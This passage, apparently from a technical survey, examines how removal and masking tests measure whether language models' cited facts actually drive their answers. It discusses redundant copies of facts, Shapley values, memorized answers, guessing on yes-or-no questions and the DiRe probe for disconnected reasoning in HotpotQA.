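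### Steps inside the model

Even a perfect removal test would show only which facts an answer depends on, not how the model combines them. Suppose one model identifies the singer of Radiohead and then looks up his birthday, while another collects every birthday in the context and then discards all but the singer's. Both need the same two sentences, and their answers could match after every possible deletion, in which case their removal scores would be identical.

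According to Jacovi and Goldberg, some tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. The two Radiohead models violate this assumption because they give the same answers but reason differently, so accurate explanations of them would have to differ.

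Li and colleagues erased parts of a model's internal representation. In one experiment, the model represented each word as a list of 50 numbers, and one of these numbers dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the model, another number became dominant. Removing both and retraining again did not reduce accuracy. Erasure had correctly identified what each trained model depended on, but it did not show what the task required or what the model did with the numbers.

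This limit matters less for an explanation that consists of cited sentences, because a list of sentences doesn't describe how or in what order the model used them. It matters more if a language model also describes its reasoning, because that description could be false even if a removal test confirms that the model needed both sentences about the singer.

### From an average to a single explanation

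A FARM score describes a model's behavior over a whole set of questions, so a user can't tell from it whether the explanation for one particular answer is faithful. Average comprehensiveness has the same limitation. An average of 0.5 could mean that every explanation accounts for half of the model's confidence, or that half of the explanations account for all of it and the rest for none.

A rough calculation with the improved baseline's scores shows how uncertain the individual results are. Suppose that removing unused facts changes 16% of answers through side effects, which is the model's c_irr(4), and that removing used facts always changes the answer. To produce a c_rel(4) of 77%, explanations must have contained at least one used fact for about 73% of questions:

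0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.16 ≈ 0.77

About 94% of the changed answers would then reflect real dependence on a cited fact, and the other 6% would be side effects of deletion.

If removing a used fact changes the answer only 90% of the time, because the model can sometimes reach the same answer without it, the estimated share of questions with a used fact in the explanation rises to about 82%. More than a third of the answers that stayed the same (8 of 23 percentage points) would still have depended on a cited fact. Under these assumptions, a changed answer is good evidence that the model used a fact it cited, but an unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that it didn't. The true rate of side effects is unknown and may differ between cited and uncited facts.

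Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies what the model does and so loses information. They therefore recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of asking whether a method is faithful. Testers could compare models and tasks, as FARM does, or find the kinds of input on which explanations are more reliable. For example, they could calculate c_rel and c_irr separately for "yes" or "no" questions and for questions with copied answers.

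The removal test needs no annotations, so a tester can run it on a single question to check one explanation. The tester deletes each cited sentence separately, then all of them together, and then everything except the cited sentences. For a three-sentence explanation, this takes five extra runs. The results show which cited sentences change the answer when removed individually, whether the answer stays the same without any of them, and whether they are enough to produce it.

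## Redundant facts and facts that are needed together

Schuff and colleagues say that if an explanation is perfect, the answer should change as soon as the tester deletes the first cited fact, "assuming no redundancy". The FARM formula doesn't adjust for redundant contexts, and many documents state the same thing twice. If the tester deletes one statement, the model can still use the other, so the answer stays the same and the deleted statement looks unused, even if the model originally took its answer from it.

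Some facts help a model only in combination. Deleting any one of them changes the answer, so each looks decisive, though the model could not reach the answer from any one alone. A multi-hop question can involve both redundant facts and facts that are needed together.

### One fact stated twice

Suppose that three sentences in a context bear on the question about the birthday of Radiohead's singer:

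- A, in the article on Radiohead: the band's singer is Thom Yorke.
- A′, in the article on Thom Yorke: he is the singer of Radiohead.
- B, in the same article: he was born on 7 October 1968.

A has a copy, A′, elsewhere in the context that establishes the same fact by itself, but B has no copy. Suppose the model uses only information from the context and answers correctly whenever it has B and at least one of A and A′.

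Deleting one fact at a time changes the answer only when that fact is B, because A and A′ each remain when the other is deleted. A tester who relied on these results would conclude that the model didn't need to know who the singer was to find the birthday. Deleting A and A′ together changes the answer, which shows that the model did need to know this.

Cumulative removal deletes several cited facts together, so it can detect the dependence on the singer's name, but only if the model cited both copies. The table below shows the result for five possible explanations, counting only these three sentences.

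| Facts cited | After removal of all cited facts | After removal of all uncited facts |
|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | changed | unchanged |
| A, B | changed | unchanged |
| A, A′ | changed | changed |
| A | unchanged | changed |
| B | changed | changed |

A model that cites A and B gets full credit, as it should, since those two sentences are enough to produce the answer. But the change comes entirely from removing B, so the result would be the same if the model had cited B and an irrelevant sentence.

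A model that cites only A gets no credit, even if it got the singer's name from A. Its explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the birthday, but the test treats it as if the model had not used A.

Copies also make silent facts harder to detect. If the model cites only B, the test has to delete both A and A′ to show that the explanation omits the singer's name. If the test deletes four of 40 uncited sentences at random, the chance that it deletes both copies is less than 1%. Copies can therefore lower both c_rel and c_irr, and a model may score differently on repetitive documents than on concise ones even if it cites facts in the same way.

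### Shapley values

Instead of deleting a fact only from the full context, a tester can average its effect over many contexts. The Shapley value does this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. For a removal test, the members are facts and the gain is the model's original answer. Let v(S) be 1 if the model gives that answer when it reads only the facts in the set S, and 0 if it doesn't. With n facts in total, the Shapley value of fact i is:

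φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The same quantity is easier to understand if we imagine adding the facts to an empty context one at a time, in random order. In the Radiohead example, a fact's Shapley value is the probability that the correct answer first appears when that fact is added.

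| Order of adding | Fact that completes the answer |
|---|---|
| A, A′, B | B |
| A′, A, B | B |
| A, B, A′ | B |
| A′, B, A | B |
| B, A, A′ | A |
| B, A′, A | A′ |

B completes the answer in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A and A′ each complete it in one order, so each has a value of 1/6. Both copies get some credit, whereas removing one fact at a time gave them none.

But the amount of credit depends on how often the context repeats a fact. Without A′, A and B would each have a value of 1/2. If m sentences name the singer, B has a value of m/(m + 1), and the m sentences share the remaining 1/(m + 1) equally. With five such sentences, B has 5/6 and each of the others has 1/30. The answer depends on the singer's name as much as before, but each sentence that gives the name now looks almost irrelevant.

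Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, argue for this method as a way to pay authors whose texts a language model summarizes. They imagine two documents with the same excellent content and a third with nothing useful. Removing one document at a time gives all three a value of nearly zero, and anyone who then discarded both good documents would lose the entire value of the summary. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between the two good documents. This is sensible for dividing a payment but less suitable for judging an explanation, because either document could have supported the whole summary alone.

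The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that an exact calculation for n documents takes 2ⁿ − 1 runs, one for every non-empty set of documents. The eight product reviews they used per query require 255 runs, and the ten paragraphs of a HotpotQA context require 1,023. Calculating exact values for the 41 sentences in that context is impractical. Weighting each review by its relevance to the query takes much less computation, but it gives extra credit to copies, and its values were off from the exact ones by more than 30% on average.

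Testers can reduce the number of runs by testing only a sample of the document sets. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, limited the runs to ten per document, so ten documents took 100 runs. For five or fewer documents, this limit is high enough to test every set. They estimated the Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, a standard approximation, but left out a step that assumes the inputs are independent, because retrieved documents often overlap.

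### Either fact or both

Shapley values also don't distinguish copies of a fact from facts that a model needs together. The table below shows three ways an answer can depend on two facts.

| How the answer depends on X and Y | Without X | Without Y | Without both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | unchanged | unchanged | changed | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both are necessary | changed | changed | changed | 1/2, 1/2 |
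| Only X matters | changed | unchanged | changed | 1, 0 |

Removing each fact separately distinguishes all three cases. An interaction score summarizes the results by counting a changed answer as 1 and an unchanged answer as 0, then subtracting both single-removal results from the joint-removal result. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if either fact is enough, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if both are necessary, and 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 if only X matters.

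*Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) compares search methods using a measure from information theory with the same sign convention. A positive value indicates redundancy, and a negative value indicates synergy, meaning that two sources together provide information that neither provides alone.

### Removing one passage or two

Both kinds of dependence could occur in HotpotQA. *CUE-R* includes a small experiment that removes two passages together. In the paper's main experiments, Qwen-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used five retrieved passages to answer questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another collection of multi-hop questions. They answered again after the tester deleted one passage, replaced it with one on a related topic that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

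| Questions and model | Number | Original | Deleted | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 200 | 58.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B | 100 | 54.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 51.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 67.0 |

Deleting a single passage halved the number of HotpotQA questions that Qwen-3 8B answered correctly. In a separate run with no passages, the model got 22% right, so losing one well-chosen passage was almost as harmful as losing all five. For most of these questions, then, the other four passages did not contain an adequate substitute for the deleted one. These figures can't be converted into c_rel because they count correct answers.

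Adding a copy had little effect on whether answers were correct, but it changed which passages the models cited. In one case, Qwen-3 8B gave the same correct answer after the duplication, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. On 60 questions, citations shifted more when the copy came first or directly after the original than when it came last.

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, point out that *CUE-R* uses real facts, some of which the models could have known already. They therefore tested the effect of repeated documents with questions about invented events, which their models answered correctly only 1% to 3% of the time without documents. Giving the models several exact copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly increase the number of correct answers. Giving them documents from different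 genres, such as a news report and a blog post about the same event, improved correctness by 17% to 47%.

Independently written copies are therefore not always interchangeable. A model may fail to find the answer when given one document but succeed when given three. Removing one of the three can change the answer even though the other two still state the fact. The Radiohead example doesn't cover this case because it is based on the assumption that either copy is always enough.

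*CUE-R* tested joint removal on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had retrieved at least two supporting passages. Deleting one passage lowered Qwen-3 8B's answer-F1 by 0.205 on average, deleting the other lowered it by 0.186, and deleting both lowered it by 0.493. *CUE-R* interprets this as evidence that passages interact, but the joint drop could be larger than either single drop without any interaction. If half the questions depended only on one passage and half only on the other, each single removal would harm half the answers and the joint removal would harm them all.

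Comparing the removals within each question is more informative. On average, deleting both passages lowered answer-F1 by only 0.046 more than the worse of the two single removals. Deleting both lowered it more than either single removal did on 10 of the 51 questions. On seven of those 10, only the joint removal lowered it at all.

In those seven cases, either passage could substitute for the other. *CUE-R* calls the cases "strong complementary" and suggests that the passages were jointly necessary, but then deleting either one would have spoiled the answer, which it did not. One of the questions asked for a book series, and the supporting passages were the articles on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model named the right series when it had at least one of the two articles, and a different series when it had neither. The remaining passages or the model's memory may have helped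 it answer from a single article.

### How often documents repeat a fact

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (October 2026) counted copies of facts in two collections of questions about long documents that include charts, tables and images. One MMLongBench-Doc question asks for the highest percentage of surveyed voters who thought there was more mudslinging than in earlier campaigns. The annotators marked a chart on page 7 that gives the figure as 92%. The figure also appears in the text on that page, and in another chart and a sentence on page 34.

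They use "fact" for the information itself and "region" for a place in the document that states it. A region is a strict copy if it gives the same value for the same thing, and a loose copy if it is less precise, such as "about a third" for 33%. Regions that establish a fact only when read together do not count as copies.

Of 154 test questions from MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% had a strict copy outside the annotated regions. The other collection, MMDocRAG, gives the model 15 candidate passages and images for each question. For 28% of 196 questions, a candidate the annotators had not marked could supply a required fact by itself. Copies are likely to be common in MMDocRAG because a search selects the candidates for their relevance to the question.

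Copies affected 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, which often give the same figure in several statements, but only one of 24 questions about tutorials. In about half of the affected MMLongBench-Doc test questions, the copy was in a different form from the annotated region, typically a sentence that repeated a value from a chart.

A language model, Claude, made all of these annotations, and two people checked a sample of 60 questions. They confirmed all 15 of the MMLongBench-Doc questions in which Claude had found strict copies and 13 of the 15 from MMDocRAG. In each collection, they also found copies in two of the 15 questions that Claude had labeled as having none. Adjusting for these errors raises the estimates to 30–33% for MMLongBench-Doc and 34–36% for MMDocRAG, but the adjustment depends on very few questions. An earlier sample of 54 MMLongBench-Doc questions gave a much higher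 estimate of 43%, and Yuan and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Copies also distort overlap scores. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 published sets of MMDocRAG outputs and found that 11.4% of the citations counted as wrong were strict copies of an annotated fact. Under the original scoring, models also had to cite every annotated region for full marks, including regions that repeated one another. Giving credit for copies reversed 11.4% of the pairwise comparisons among the 65 better systems. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task, which cited few passages, rose from 20th to 4th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cited many more, fell from 9th to 19th.

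### Masking one copy or all of them

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that a removal test can easily confuse:

- Region necessity: does the answer change when the tester removes this region?
- Fact dependence: does the answer change when the tester removes every region that states this fact?
- Source attribution: which of these regions did the model read?

In the Radiohead example, A is unnecessary, but the answer depends on the singer's name. Neither result shows whether the model read the name in A or in A′.

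To measure how often answers to the first two questions differ, Yuan and colleagues covered parts of documents with gray boxes. They used 56 facts that had a copy on another page and 98 control facts whose key words or numbers seemed to occur only in the annotated region. Each model received six pages, including the annotated page and, if there was one, the page with the copy. Three models took images of the pages as input, and the fourth, Qwen3-4B, took their text, with a placeholder for each masked line.

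The table below covers only questions that each model answered correctly before masking. The "dependence missed" column gives the share of answers that stayed correct when the annotated region was masked but became wrong when Yuan and colleagues masked every region they had identified. All figures except the number of answers are percentages.

| Model | Answers with a copy | Survived masking of annotated region | Survived masking of all regions | Dependence missed (95% interval) | Controls that survived masking |
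|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 | 55.2 (37–75) | 15.7 (of 51) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 46.2 (27–67) | 20.4 (of 54) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 | 40.6 (23–59) | 33.3 (of 75) |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 (38–76) | 11.4 (of 44) |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 25 of 29 answers stayed the same when only the annotated region was masked, and nine stayed the same when every known region was masked. Testing the annotated region alone would have missed the dependence on the document in 16 cases. Among the controls, where no copy should have been available, eight of 51 answers stayed the same. This contrast is good evidence that the non-control answers stayed the same because of copies, not because of a general weakness of masking.

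Yuan and colleagues also masked random lines with the same total area. This changed between 3.7% and 10.1% of answers, far fewer than masking every copy did.

Another check gave a mixed result. Before running the models, Yuan and colleagues decided that at most 20% of controls should survive masking, not counting those that a model could answer without the document. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-4B passed with 14.0% and 11.6%. InternVL3-8B narrowly failed with 20.4%, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed with 28.4%. In most of the surviving cases, the fact was still somewhere in the six pages, for example in a picture that the text search could not read. Excluding those cases lowers the rates to 6.5% and 9.4%, but they decided to do this only after seeing the results.

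Missed copies of this kind make the main effect look smaller, because the answer stays the same under both forms of masking. The effect also looks smaller when a model can answer from memory, without any of the regions.

The percentages are still imprecise, since each is based on 25 to 32 answers and the facts were not a random sample. The experiment also guaranteed that a copy was present, so it shows how often tests of single regions miss dependence when there is a copy to find, not that they miss half of all dependence. This situation is realistic, though, because for half of the MMLongBench-Doc questions with a copy on another page, an ordinary keyword search returned both pages among its top five.

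These errors matter when software acts on the result. EVICT, a method from 2026, masks the region a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had cited the annotated region each time, such a test would have withheld 86% of its correct answers to questions with copies of the fact. When Yuan and colleagues asked the model to mark the region, only 18% of its usable boxes overlapped any region that stated the fact, so they drew no conclusion about how EVICT performs in practice.

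Masking can also bias the choice of test questions. DocAttriBench, a collection of questions about where answers appear on a page, finds the correct region by masking parts of the page and leaves out ambiguous cases. Of the questions Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68% of those without copies but only 37% of those with copies. A method that performs well on such a collection may do worse on ordinary documents.

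### Finding the copies

To remove every copy, the tester has to find them first. Yuan and colleagues developed a procedure that uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this:

1. Show the model the region under test, with the question and answer, and have it write down the fact and the words or numbers that identify it.
2. Collect blocks of text from elsewhere in the document that contain those words or numbers, along with others that a keyword search ranks highly.
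3. Show the model each block and ask whether it establishes the same fact by itself.
4. Mask the original region and every block that the model accepts.

They compared this with a simpler rule that masks every block containing one of the identifying words or numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that remained correct after masking.

| Text masked | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
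|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated region only | 86.2 | 76.9 | 76.0 |
| Region and verified copies | 37.9 | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| Region and all blocks with matching words or numbers | 20.7 | 19.2 | 8.0 |
| All annotated regions, in whole blocks | 24.1 | 23.1 | 20.0 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, verified masking lowered survival by 48.3 points, which is 78% of the 62.1-point drop from masking all the annotated regions. The percentage was nearly the same for the other two models. Masking the same amount of unrelated text made little difference.

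The simpler rule lowered survival further but masked three times as much area as the verified method. Only 27% of the blocks it added were real copies, compared with 61% with verification, because a number such as 41% can mean unrelated things in different parts of a document. The simpler rule also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5% of controls, versus 3.3% with verification. When deleting unrelated information changes an answer, a tester can wrongly conclude that the answer depended on the fact being tested.

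The verified method still missed many copies. Across the whole set of documents, it found only 55% of the pages with copies, even after a reviewer accepted ten copies it had found that were missing from the original annotation. Yuan and colleagues had required 70% in advance. The method did better in the masking experiment, where it found a copy for 21 of the 29 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Overlooking a single copy of a fact can distort a test's result. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in retrieved passages, such as a date, with a false one. If a model still gave the original value, they concluded that it had answered from memory. Their first version of the test left the original value in the passages' titles. When they replaced it there too, the share of answers that appeared to come from memory fell by roughly half.

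Abbas and colleagues also tested how well removing one passage at a time distinguishes answers based on the passages from answers based on memory. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67 for six models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeated facts are one reason for such weak results. If two passages state the same value, removing either one leaves the model with a source for its answer, so the removal can affect the answer as little as if the model had relied on memory.

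### Which remedy answers which question

A tester who suspects that several sentences state the same fact can group them, remove them as a set, or average each sentence's effect over many contexts. The table below compares these methods with removing one sentence at a time, using the Radiohead example.

| Method | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | Is this sentence necessary, given all the others? | Only B is |
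| Removal of all copies together | Does the answer depend on this information? | It depends on the singer's name and on the birthday |
| Shapley values for sentences | How much does each sentence add, averaged over all possible contexts? | A 1/6, A′ 1/6, B 2/3 |
| Shapley values for groups of copies | How much does each piece of information add? | Name 1/2, birthday 1/2 |

Removing all copies of a fact together is the best way to test answer-explanation coupling. An explanation needs to cite the singer's name only once, and it should get credit for citing any of the copies. To adapt FARM, the tester would delete each cited fact along with its copies. A copy of a cited fact should not count as an uncited fact, because deleting it along with the original would change the answer and wrongly raise c_irr.

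This requires a reliable way to identify copies. If none is available, the tester can search for sets of sentences whose removal changes the answer. The smallest set here is B alone, but further searching will show that removing both A and A′ also changes the answer. These two sets fully describe the dependence, since the model needs B and either A or A′. However, the search becomes impractical if a long document repeats the fact many times.

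Averaging over subsets does not require the tester to identify copies, but it spreads the credit among them. Yuan and colleagues observed this with ContextCite, a method that deletes random parts of a context and fits a linear model to the results. When a copy was present, the annotated block received about a third of its score in controls, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. Together, the blocks that stated the fact scored about the same as a single block in a control. The rankings of individual blocks varied considerably with the number of deletions, so only the averages are reliable.

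Grouping copies before calculating Shapley values restores the credit that the copies lose and reduces the computation needed. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's method, Cluster Shapley, groups documents with similar meanings, treats each group as one document and divides its value equally among the members. In the Radiohead example, it would give A and A′ 1/4 each and B 1/2. Ye and Yoganarasimhan present the method as an approximation to ordinary Shapley values, which would be lower for A and A′ and higher for B. The Cluster Shapley values may be better for an explanation, because B's value and the combined value of the copies both stay at 1/2 however many times the documents name the singer.

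Grouping single sentences by similarity of meaning is risky because similar sentences can state different facts, such as the area of Ghanzi and the area of the Kalahari. Yuan and colleagues instead asked a model whether two sentences establish the same fact, which is slower but closer to what the test requires.

*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation in another way. A language model splits an answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the weighted sum of the best score for each point, so a copy adds nothing to a point that another source in the set supports equally well. The Shapley values can then be calculated from these scores without further model runs. But this method measures which sources support the answer, and a source can support an answer that the model took from elsewhere. Because only the best source counts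 for each point, the method also cannot directly represent a point that requires two sources together.

None of these methods can show whether the model took the singer's name from A or A′, because swapping the two sentences leaves every result the same. A tester could put a different name in one of them and see which name the model gives. But the two sentences would then contradict each other, and a model that follows one sentence when they conflict may not have relied on it when they agreed.

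## Answers that do not need the facts: memory, shortcuts and guesses

A model's answer may stay the same even after a tester deletes a cited fact and every copy of it. The model may have memorized the answer in training, infer it from a surface cue in the remaining text, or guess it from a small number of options. The test result is then the same as if the cited fact had been irrelevant.

### How an answer survives

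Parametric memory is knowledge stored in a model's weights, which the model can use without any context. The models that Schuff and colleagues tested could make little use of it, because they could only answer "yes", "no" or with words copied from the context. A language model can answer in any words. If a tester deletes every sentence about Radiohead's singer and asks for his birthday, the model may still answer "7 October 1968" from memory, even if it took the date from the text before the deletion.

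Memory lowers c_rel even for faithful explanations. Suppose a model takes all its answers from the facts it cites, but also remembers the answers to 30% of the questions. If it gives the remembered answer whenever the facts are removed, c_rel cannot exceed 0.7.

A model may also have memorized only some of the facts it needs. If it has memorized that Thom Yorke sings in Radiohead but not when he was born, deleting the sentence that names him as the singer has no effect, while deleting his birthday changes the answer.

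A surface cue is a feature of the text that points to an answer without establishing it. Suppose the question asks where a band formed, and the model cites a sentence that gives the place as Seattle. The tester deletes this sentence, but another still says that the band recorded its first album in Seattle. The remaining sentence does not repeat the deleted fact, because bands often record away from home. But if Seattle is the only place name in the text, a model that looks for a place will still return it. The model may have used this shortcut from the start, in which case the cited sentence was an unused fact. Unlike a remembered answer, this one depends on the context, and deleting every mention of Seattle would probably change it.

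Guessing matters most when a question has few possible answers. Yes-or-no questions are the obvious case, but "Which river is longer, the Tay or the Clyde?" also has only two plausible answers, both named in the question.

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers can also get the answer from that reasoning after the facts are removed. In one experiment on HotpotQA, *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) used a separate call to DeepSeek-V4-Pro to produce the final answer from the evidence and the written reasoning. Removing all the evidence from this call changed only 6.9% of the answers, while removing the reasoning changed 23.9%. Presumably the reasoning already contained most of what the model needed. A tester should therefore delete facts before the model begins to reason, and discard any reasoning it wrote with the full context.

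### How guessing limits the score

On yes-or-no questions, c_rel stays well below 1 even if every answer depends on the cited facts. Let p be the share of original answers that are "yes". Suppose that without the cited facts the model cannot tell the questions apart, and answers "yes" with the same probability q to all of them. The expected share of changed answers is:

c_rel = p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q

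If half the original answers are "yes", c_rel is 0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.5 for any value of q, so it is the same whether the model guesses at random or always gives the same answer. FARM is then at most 0.5, even if removing uncited facts never changes an answer.

If 60% of the original answers are "yes", c_rel is 0.4 for a model that always answers "yes" without the facts and 0.6 for one that always answers "no". The limit is higher when there are more options. A model that guesses at random among four equally likely options changes its answer 75% of the time.

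The mix of questions therefore affects the score. If a fifth of the questions are yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, and nobody could guess the answers to the rest, c_rel can reach only 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Two models' scores are comparable only if the models answer the same questions or the tester reports yes-or-no questions separately.

For a balanced set, the tester can correct for guessing by doubling c_rel. If c_rel is 0.3, about 60% of the answers probably depended on the cited facts, and half of those stayed the same by chance. This correction assumes that deletion has no side effects.

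Separating the original "yes" answers from the original "no" answers also helps. A model that answers "no" whenever it finds no evidence will change all of its "yes" answers and none of its "no" answers. The average of these two rates is 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

### Controls

The simplest control is to give the model the question with no context, as *CUE-R* did. For questions about images, the equivalent is to replace the image with a blank one. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) did this for 3,362 yes-or-no questions about medical images, keeping the image size, the question and the two options the same.

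The tester can then keep only the questions that the model fails without context. This made only a modest difference for GPT-6.1 Sol in the masking experiment by Yuan and colleagues. The share of its control answers that survived masking fell from 33.3% to 28.4%, leaving 19 answers. For 14 of them, the fact was still in the pages because the search for copies had missed it, and the other five remain unexplained.

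This filter does not rule out correct guesses. A model that guesses at random will answer about half of the balanced yes-or-no questions correctly without context. The tester will discard those as known and keep the rest, but the model can still guess the rest correctly later. The filter also misses partial knowledge. A model that knows the singer's name but not his birthday fails the Radiohead question without context, so the question stays in the test, and the sentence that gives his name still looks unused. To detect this, the tester would have to ask about each fact separately.

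A run without context also can't show whether a model relied on surface cues, because it removes the cues too. A tester who suspects that a model answered "Seattle" because it was the only place name in the context could add an unrelated sentence that mentions Portland. If the answer then changes to "Portland", the model was not relying on a sentence that says where the band formed.

Filtering also leaves obscure questions. A model may rely on documents more for these than for questions about well-known facts, so the result may not apply to the questions users usually ask.

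Testers can discard fewer questions if they ask about invented entities. The models that Ross and colleagues tested could answer almost no questions about invented events without documents. Facts newer than a model's training data have a similar advantage and let testers use real documents, but testers must write new questions for each new model. Some recent facts are also predictable, such as the host of an annual event that never moves. Neither method prevents guessing, since a yes-or-no question about two invented bridges is as easy to guess as one about real bridges, so testers still need to run the model without context.

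Another control is to let the model reply that the question cannot be answered, and to count this as a changed answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a photograph of a woman pushing a stroller. When the stroller was edited out, Qwen3.5-9B switched from "stroller" to "none", the option for when the image does not show the answer. Without this option, the model would have had to guess.

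If a model declines to answer 80% of yes-or-no questions after the facts are removed, and guesses on the rest, the limit on c_rel rises from 0.5 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But models often fail to decline when they should. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested more than 30 models on recognizing when a text was inadequate, and found systematic failures that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reduced. A model may therefore repeat its answer after the facts are removed because it is bad at refusing, even if it has no other source for that answer.

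Developers can train models to decline to answer when evidence is missing. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) gives a model progressively more evidence for each question. The model learns to decline until the evidence is sufficient, and then to keep its answer when redundant evidence is added. *DeFacto* (2025) trains a model to answer "unknown" when a mask covers the relevant part of an image. Other training examples mask irrelevant parts, so that the model learns to respond to the missing evidence and not to the mask. Because this training changes the model, a removal test on the trained version does not show how the original behaves.

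### Disconnected reasoning in HotpotQA

In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) measured how much of a model's HotpotQA score could come from a shortcut they called disconnected reasoning, in which the model finds each supporting fact without using the other. In their example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting fact is that the Cold War started in 1947, and the other is that India became independent that year. If India is the only country in the context with a date of independence, a model can answer without knowing when the Cold War started.

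Their test, the DiRe probe, is itself a removal test. For a question with two supporting paragraphs, it works as follows:

1. Delete one supporting paragraph, run the model, and record its answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that paragraph, delete the other one, and do the same.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers and compare it with the correct one.

If this answer is correct, the model could reach it without having both paragraphs at once. Trivedi and colleagues gave credit only to the extent that the model also answered correctly with the full context, so lucky answers on the shortened contexts could not raise the result.

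XLNet, then a recent language model, scored 71.9 answer-F1 after training on HotpotQA. Only 17.5 of those points required combining both paragraphs. The model could have scored the other 54.4 through disconnected reasoning, without combining them. The older HotpotQA baseline gained about as many points from combining paragraphs as XLNet did. On a joint measure of answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet scored 14 points higher than the baseline, but only three of those points came from combining facts.

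Two checks support the method. A version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions, as expected of a model capable only of disconnected reasoning. In case the missing paragraphs had confused their models, Trivedi and colleagues also trained them briefly on shortened contexts, using 1% or 5% of the probe data. This barely changed the results.

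The probe shows what a model can do when it sees the paragraphs separately. It doesn't prove that the model answers without connecting them when it has both. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe unfairly penalizes a model that has already learned one of the facts and connects it properly with the other. This problem is probably worse for current language models, which have learned far more facts than XLNet had.

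FARM can miss disconnected reasoning because deleting both cited facts removes the only statement about India, which makes the answer almost certain to change. Removing a single fact can reveal disconnected reasoning, since the answer stays the same when only the date of the Cold War is missing.

Trivedi and colleagues also made the questions harder to answer by shortcuts. For each question with two supporting paragraphs, they gave the model three contexts, one with both paragraphs and two with one missing. The model had to identify which context was sufficient, and any mistake meant a score of zero for the question. An XLNet model trained to exploit shortcuts as well as it could reached an answer-F1 of 59.8 on the original questions but only 40.7 on the new version. A model that finds each fact independently handles one fact the same way whether or not the other is present, so it does badly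 at recognizing insufficient evidence.

### Citations for remembered answers

A language model may cite a document for an answer it has memorized. In the Command R+ experiment described earlier, Wallat and colleagues looked for this by planting words from an answer in other documents. The experiment measured something narrower than its often-cited main result, that "up to 57%" of citations are unfaithful.

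The experiment used 1,444 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The retrieved passages were about 100 tokens long, and the phrases the model attached citations to had a median length of four tokens. Wallat and colleagues added one such phrase to one of three kinds of passage and ran the model again. They discarded cases where the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

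| Passage that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared | Model cited the passage for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited, for the kind of passage with the highest rate, not the share of its original citations that were unfaithful. In one example, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages. Wallat and colleagues then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage as well as the original two. The new citation is clearly bad, but the two original ones may have been faithful.

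The experiment also doesn't show how many answers came from memory, but Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered passages could have supplied the answers. When they gave the model only the altered passage, the phrase reappeared in 14% to 21% of the cases in which the model had cited that passage. When they gave it only the passages it had originally cited, the figure was roughly 30% to 40%.

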